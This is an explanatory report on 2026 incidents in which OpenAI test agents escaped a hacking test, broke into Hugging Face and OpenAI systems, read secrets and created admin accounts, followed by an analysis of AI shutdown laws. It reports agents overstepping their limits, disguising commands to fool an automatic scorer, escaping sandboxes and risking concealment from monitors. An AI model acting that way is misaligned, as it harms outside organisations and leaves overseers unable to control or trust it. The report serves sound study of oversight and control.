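Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. By then most of the attack was over. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* total 17,613 actions from 9 to 13 July, 94% of them before Monday the 13th. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

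The company could defend only its own machines. It did not know which model was attacking or who was running it, so it had nobody to ask to shut the model down. When staff tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own hardware and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

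The attack shrank before OpenAI knew about it, because many of the agents' runs ended at once early on 12 July. These included a large part of two batches that had started at different times. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the runs ended, but if the cause was a time limit, that limit did more to stop the attack than OpenAI's staff did.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

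### The alert of 19 July

Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network. On Sunday 19 July the company's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's credentials.

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Monitoring raises the alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of a machine that runs Artifactory | 3 h 56 min |
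| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:34 | Agents solve a challenge in the hacking test | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55 on 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, which might help an agent hide its activity from the people trying to stop it. If this alert had counted as severe under OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, the runs would have stopped by about 12:35, two hours before agents read the secrets.

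Responders did not yet know they were dealing with the Hugging Face attackers. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission the following day.

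### Ten days to find every copy

The clean-up took longer than stopping the test. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 Artifactory folders that the agents had used for messages, and blocked anyone from starting the test again.

By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that used the experimental model and its close relatives, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and inference related to the main model and any models derived from it. Staff still found one little-used version from the same family, which they shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI controlled all the systems involved, which ought to make this the easiest case for an off switch.

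Material the agents left behind also remained usable after their runs ended. A different experimental model carried out one of the break-ins on 19 July. Its agents found a secret signing key and code for forging access passes, which earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Even if OpenAI had ended every run of the first model on 13 July, the key and code would still have been there for the second. On 9 July, agents had also obtained access passes that were valid for a year.

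OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to prevent responders from ending a run, but the agents did tamper with records. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised one command as another in some places, always on a small scale, to try to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors receive. If those logs were altered, the people relying on them might never learn that there was something to stop.

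The breach also led OpenAI to stop work that had not gone wrong. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release, as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI said in its policy newsletter that the point was to keep its safeguards ahead of its models' capabilities, "not to stop progress".

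### A widely used model goes offline

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June for a legal reason, US export controls, and the models returned about 18 days later.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer can withdraw a model in wide use. It is much weaker evidence about emergencies, where staff have to find a misbehaving agent and stop it before it does more damage.

A service withdrawn for 18 days in a year is available for only about 95% of it. If a business had used Fable 5 to check 200 invoices a day, it would have had 3,600 waiting when the withdrawal ended, unless staff or another model had been ready to take over. A developer that expects a stop to last for weeks has a strong reason to delay it, so it needs a plan for restoring service as well as one for stopping it.

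### Files opened in June and noticed in August

Also in June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files from Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people. This was discovered only in August, one to three months later. A faster off switch would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. By August, the most useful thing would have been a complete record of which files the agent had opened and where it had sent their contents.

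Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites that summer. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys for government data, though they gathered only public information. Agents also took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's site, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

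OpenAI disclosed these incidents on 25 September. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, so many of these organisations probably learned of the unauthorised activity long after it ended.

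### The September pause

OpenAI noticed the next escape, through DNS requests, within minutes. It stopped the training run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That dates the start of the pause to 20 September, when other accounts say the incident itself happened. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which is probably an error. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, hours after the disclosure about federal websites, so early reports connected the two.

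OpenAI used the time to test its own defences by having teams of its agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws and wrong settings to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found, cut off frontier training from the internet, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of routes that take more effort.

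Outsiders have not confirmed all the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The company expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

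### Where the time went

The table gives the delays for each case. For July, it counts from the moment agents regained internet access.

| Case | Until someone noticed | From notice to stop | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifactory takeover, 26 June | About a day until an alert about related activity | 8 days, until OpenAI took Artifactory offline | A model that had learned to use the message board |
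| Agents online again, 8 July | 11.5 days at OpenAI | 5.6 hours until responders began ending runs | Administrator accounts for hours, one model version for 10 days |
| Medicare files, June | 1 to 3 months | Too late to prevent the access | Whatever the agent had copied or passed on |
| Training run, September | Up to 15 minutes | A person reviewed the alert after 3 minutes, and OpenAI then stopped the run | Flaws that OpenAI found during an 11-day pause |
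| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Nothing to detect | A legal withdrawal of about 18 days | Customers' own software |

In July, agents had about 281 hours between regaining internet access and the first stop order. Only 2% of that time came after the alert of 19 July. An instant off switch would still have helped that day, because agents read the secrets and took over machines between the alert and the order, but it would not have helped Hugging Face. Detection was the main weakness by then. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had not been running them on these tests.

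In late June, OpenAI had detected the problem and decided not to stop. The team that saw the message board in May had not passed on what it knew in a way that reached the people in charge. Better information on 27 June would have taken almost no effort to provide and might have prevented the whole incident.

The command that ends a run did not fail in any of these cases, but OpenAI lacked a quick way to find everything it needed to stop. It therefore began building tools to stop tests by type, agent or task, and later introduced Control Room.

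OpenAI's monitoring of long sessions can now trigger automatic pauses, according to IT Brief New Zealand, but these might not have helped in June. Engineers have to teach a monitor to tolerate hacking during a hacking test, so it could make the same mistake the staff made on 27 June.

### Were these ordinary engineering failures?

Considerable evidence supports Gary McGraw's view that bad engineering was to blame for the breach. Many separate jobs shared one set of Artifactory credentials, and anyone on the system could read parts of its storage without logging in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. When OpenAI later added the instructions and software that its public products use, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test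 fell more than 100-fold in some experiments.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises companies to take traditional precautions by isolating whatever runs code, keeping credentials short-lived and watching the accounts that machines use. It considers the attacker's speed and independence new, but not its methods. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, compares the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and asks why OpenAI does not face charges. Like McGraw, he holds the people who ran the experiment responsible.

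Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is more alarmed. Writing for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one people get. The investigation found that some agents refused to join the attack, but others joined even though they recognised that it went beyond their tasks. One paused because it doubted it had permission, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

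McGraw's explanation fits the causes of the breach better than it fits what happened after the repairs. In most machines, a repaired fault stays fixed. OpenAI closed one route through Artifactory in early July, and agents found another within about a day of the tests restarting. OpenAI spent much of August strengthening its research systems, but a settings error still let a model out in September. Good engineering would have prevented much of the damage, but engineers here must plan for a system that keeps looking for mistakes and be able to stop it when it finds one.

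## Who may order a shutdown, and when?

OpenAI decided for itself when to stop its agents in July and September. The US government had to use export controls to force the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) finds no AI-specific American law that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create such a power.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

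Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the draft of 13 July that Lieu posted, the law would apply to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. If an hour on an H100 chip cost $2.50, that sum would buy 40 million chip-hours. At 40% of the chip's rated speed, this comes to

4 × 10⁷ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

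nearly six times the level at which the Sanders and Casar bills would require a review. A threshold in dollars also drifts upwards. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, $100 million will buy almost three times as many operations after three years. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could correct for this, because it would have to update the definitions every year.

A company would come under the law only if it

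- operates such a system, or a larger system that contains it
- offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar
- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

The revenue condition works poorly for new models. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, so Astra earned nothing in 2025. If the condition applies to each model separately, the law would not have covered Astra in its first months, when people had the least experience with it. If it applies to all of a company's large models combined, OpenAI would probably have met it from the start. DHS could settle by rule which reading applies, but a new company with a powerful model and few customers would be exempt under either.

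DHS would have 90 days from enactment to require each covered company to keep the ability to

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company could slow a model, switch off one of its capabilities, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. The list does not mention training runs, although OpenAI's September escape happened during one.

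### Incidents and orders

DHS could order a company to act once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
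- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill defines "loss of control" much more broadly than Barnett and Scher do. Its examples include a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains access to its own weights. Read literally, the definition would also cover an invoice-processing agent that started opening bank accounts. Only the item on deaths and damage requires harm, so DHS would have wide discretion. The main limit is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

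DHS could still act too late. Perez points out that its power depends on a completed incident, not on imminent harm. If tests suggested that a model was about to cause a disaster, DHS could not order a stop until the model had done something on the list.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The company would then have to save the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practical, and confirm that it had complied. The Department of Homeland Security would check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress.

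| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| 48 hours after the order | Last chance for the company to ask DHS to reconsider, though the order stays in force meanwhile |
| 5 days after that request | DHS must answer, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 15 days after the company learns of an incident | The company must have reported it to DHS |
| 60 days after the order | Last chance to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it |

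A company could therefore be shut down for a week before DHS had to answer its request. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model.

DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the law, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher fine would ruin a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay than to obey. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

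### A model that escapes during a test

The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presents it as an answer to that breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test with an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

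The law may not cover a model that its developer has never offered to anyone else, even if the model breaks out of a hacking test and into another firm's servers. This may be true even if the developer earns billions from other models.

If customers already use the model, the dispute is over the exclusion for testing. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in "a controlled environment". DHS could argue that the environment stopped being controlled when the model got out, so whatever the model did on the other firm's servers counts. The company could reply that the test was still running, and that the bill doesn't require a controlled environment for "other structured testing", a term it leaves undefined. Both readings are plausible, and officials who doubt their authority could lose hours to the argument.

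Even on the wider reading, the law would have made little difference in July. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version of the model. Before 20 July, nobody could have told DHS which company to give an order to.

Tests are excluded for a good reason. Researchers deliberately provoke models into sabotaging shutdown, and companies would have a reason to test less if every sabotage they provoked became a federal incident. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a model acts on a system outside the test. It could also extend the law to unreleased models from any company that already meets the revenue condition. With both changes, the law would apply to the July breach and probably to the September escape.

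### Other laws and proposals

California nearly imposed a broader duty two years earlier. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, the resulting model and every derivative they controlled. Some operators of computing clusters would have needed a similar ability. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would order a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His September 2026 order directs a panel to study shutoffs that independent experts could verify, but it does not yet require any company to build one.

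In May 2026, British MPs proposed an amendment that would have allowed data centres to be ordered to shut down, provided for drills, and created a right to challenge an order in court. This would have filled a gap. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found none in force that covers the chips, the power supply or the servers an agent runs on. Britain still had no binding AI statute in July.

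Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a stop button "or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. The organisation that uses the system assigns someone to oversee it, and that person may press the button, but no public authority may. The Act doesn't define a safe state. For an agent with payments in progress, it could mean finishing them, cancelling them or freezing them halfway.

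The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A separate article of the Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

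In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an official could order a company to activate one it hasn't built. Vietnam's law has fewer gaps. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension.

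| Measure | Who may order or carry out a stop | What permits it | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
| S.B. 1047, California | The developer | Conditions it sets in advance | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Newsom's order, California | Nobody yet | Not yet decided | A study by a panel |
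| AI Act, Article 14, EU | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgement | Law, with its duties postponed |
| Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, South Korea | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Law on Artificial Intelligence, Vietnam | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |

Only seven of Perez's 40 documents contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam apply to a running system. The others mostly concern suspending a service or its use. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report models that deceive them to evade controls, but neither law lets the officials who receive the reports interrupt the model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

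### What has stopped harmful AI so far?

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, also studied how harmful AI systems have been stopped in practice. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to identify independently from the reports on each incident what had stopped the system or, if nothing had, whether anything could have. He resolved disagreements between the models by a set procedure and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

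Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%. In 340 of the 972, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible only in principle. Perez attributes 506 of these cases to a lack of legal authority and 126 to a lack of technology.

COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, is his main example of missing authority. Its inaccuracy and racial bias were well documented, but no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw it. Missing technology contributed to a death in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky.

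| Cases where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| **All harms** | **506** | **126** |
| Agents only, all harms | 5 | 30 |

Perez's claim that the missing element was usually legal is therefore true of the database as a whole but not of agents. The result for agents is also weak evidence about systems like OpenAI's, because 23 of the 30 cases with missing technology involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

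The 80% is also hard to generalise. People are less likely to report a system stopped before it did any harm, so the database probably makes stops look rarer than they are. The legal share depends heavily on Perez's choice to class deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, although platforms cannot reliably screen for them. The two models' judgements of whether a stop was feasible matched in only about 60% of incidents. When Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases where the judgements matched, he changed five.

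His count of the 241 successful stops depends less on such judgements. People with the authority to act were responsible for most of them. Companies withdrew 76 systems themselves, government agencies stopped 58, courts stopped 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Only 32 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system.

Authority is not enough either, as the 340 unused opportunities show. Perez gives the example of pilots, who must abandon a landing if their approach is unstable but do so only about 3% of the time.

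### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

Whoever can order a shutdown has to decide on uncertain evidence. A shutdown makes sense when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of the shutdown divided by the harm it would avert. If a shutdown costs $200 million and would avert $10 billion of harm, that threshold is 2%.

An official who stops systems when the chance of disaster is exactly 2% will be wrong 49 times in 50. The 50 stops will cost $10 billion, the same as the harm averted by the one that was needed. The public will see the 49 needless shutdowns but not the disaster that the other one prevented. Officials therefore have a strong incentive to wait for more certainty than the rule requires, and a law meant to make them act early has to protect them when a reasonable decision turns out to be wrong.

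The rule also depends on how good the alarms are. Suppose one in every 1,000 situations that a monitor checks is dangerous, and the monitor catches 90% of those. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations, the chance that a given alarm is real is

0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999) ≈ 8.3%,

which justifies a shutdown. If it raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless situations, the chance falls to about 0.9%, and shutting down would cost more on average than it saved.

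A cheaper measure may still be worthwhile at 0.9%. If slowing the model costs $20 million and averts half the harm, or $5 billion, it is worth doing when the probability of harm exceeds 20 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4%. A full shutdown would then cost another $180 million and avert the other $5 billion, so it is worth doing only above 180 ÷ 5,000, or 3.6%.

| Probability of harm | Best response in this example |
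|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | Keep the model running and investigate |
| 0.4% to 3.6% | Slow the model |
| Above 3.6% | Shut it down |

A middle option lets officials act earlier and raises the threshold for a full shutdown from 2% to 3.6%. This is a good argument for the graduated scheme in the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require DHS to consider the scheme but not to adopt it.

The rule also shows why a company should not be the only one to decide. If a company would lose the whole $200 million by stopping but expects to pay only $1 billion of the $10 billion in harm, its own threshold is 20%. Between 2% and 20%, the company would keep the model running although the public would be better off if it stopped. An official with the power to order a stop could close that gap. A law that made the company liable for all the harm could also close it, provided the company could afford to pay.

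### Hospitals and businesses that depend on the model

Stopping a model can also lead to deaths. If a hospital uses the model to decide which emergency patients to see first, an abrupt shutdown could delay treatment for the people who need it most. DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules on what companies must be able to do. For an emergency order, the bill requires only that the action be proportionate to the incident.

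Older laws deal more directly with the danger of a sudden stop. Cutting the power to a chemical plant mid-reaction can cause the explosion that the stop was meant to prevent. US federal law therefore allows for a stop in "a safe and orderly manner" when a court halts a dangerous workplace. Perez finds no AI law that sets out the order in which to stop the parts of a system.

He proposes legally requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without the AI, enough to sort patients, authorise payments or supply water. This would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong, but would make it easier to stop a dangerous model early. If fallback systems reduced the cost of a stop from $200 million to $50 million, the threshold in the example would fall from 2% to 0.5%.

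Narrower orders would help too. If the danger came from one group of customers, DHS could order the company to suspend their accounts and leave the hospital's connected. This works only if investigators can tell which accounts are responsible. In July, that took OpenAI days, even on its own network.

### Could a government abuse the power?

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the measure is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop competing to do better.

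His doubt about emergencies is reasonable, since the July agents needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. But the bill would also require companies to keep their own means of stopping a model, which they could use without waiting for DHS. The worry about a false baseline applies to companies that already do more than the law would demand, but a legal minimum would be an improvement for a company with no rehearsed shutdown procedure.

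The danger of political abuse is harder to dismiss. A president might want to punish a company that had criticised the government. Most large models sometimes do things their developers did not intend, so DHS could probably find behaviour that fitted the bill's definition of loss of control. The company's service would be offline for days before anyone had to answer its objections, and the public might never see the evidence, because the bill exempts from disclosure the non-public information that companies submit.

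However, the government can already do much of this without the bill. For its June order, it named a method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, it would have had to identify a covered incident, report to Congress and defend the order in court. Perez would also require written reasons, conditions for restarting the model, and a short time limit that officials could extend only by showing a fresh need. Most of these checks would apply after the model had stopped, so they would hardly slow an emergency response. The time limit is especially important because the power is too open-ended without an expiry date.

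President Trump may veto the bill in any case. Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override him, which would require many Republican votes. By 5 October, nine Democrats and two Republicans had joined Lieu as sponsors, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk.

The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new session begins on 3 January 2027. Lieu could reintroduce it from a stronger position, since House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is also drafting a bill on testing and audits that would let states go further than federal law. The original version of a rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports.

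Trump seems to object more to binding rules than to shutdowns. The voluntary accord he signed with AI companies in September contains nothing about halting a system, but his administration had forced Anthropic's models offline three months earlier. Supporters of the bill could point out to him that it would give his own Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns. Democrats who vote for it have to accept that, until January 2029, a Trump appointee would decide which models to stop.
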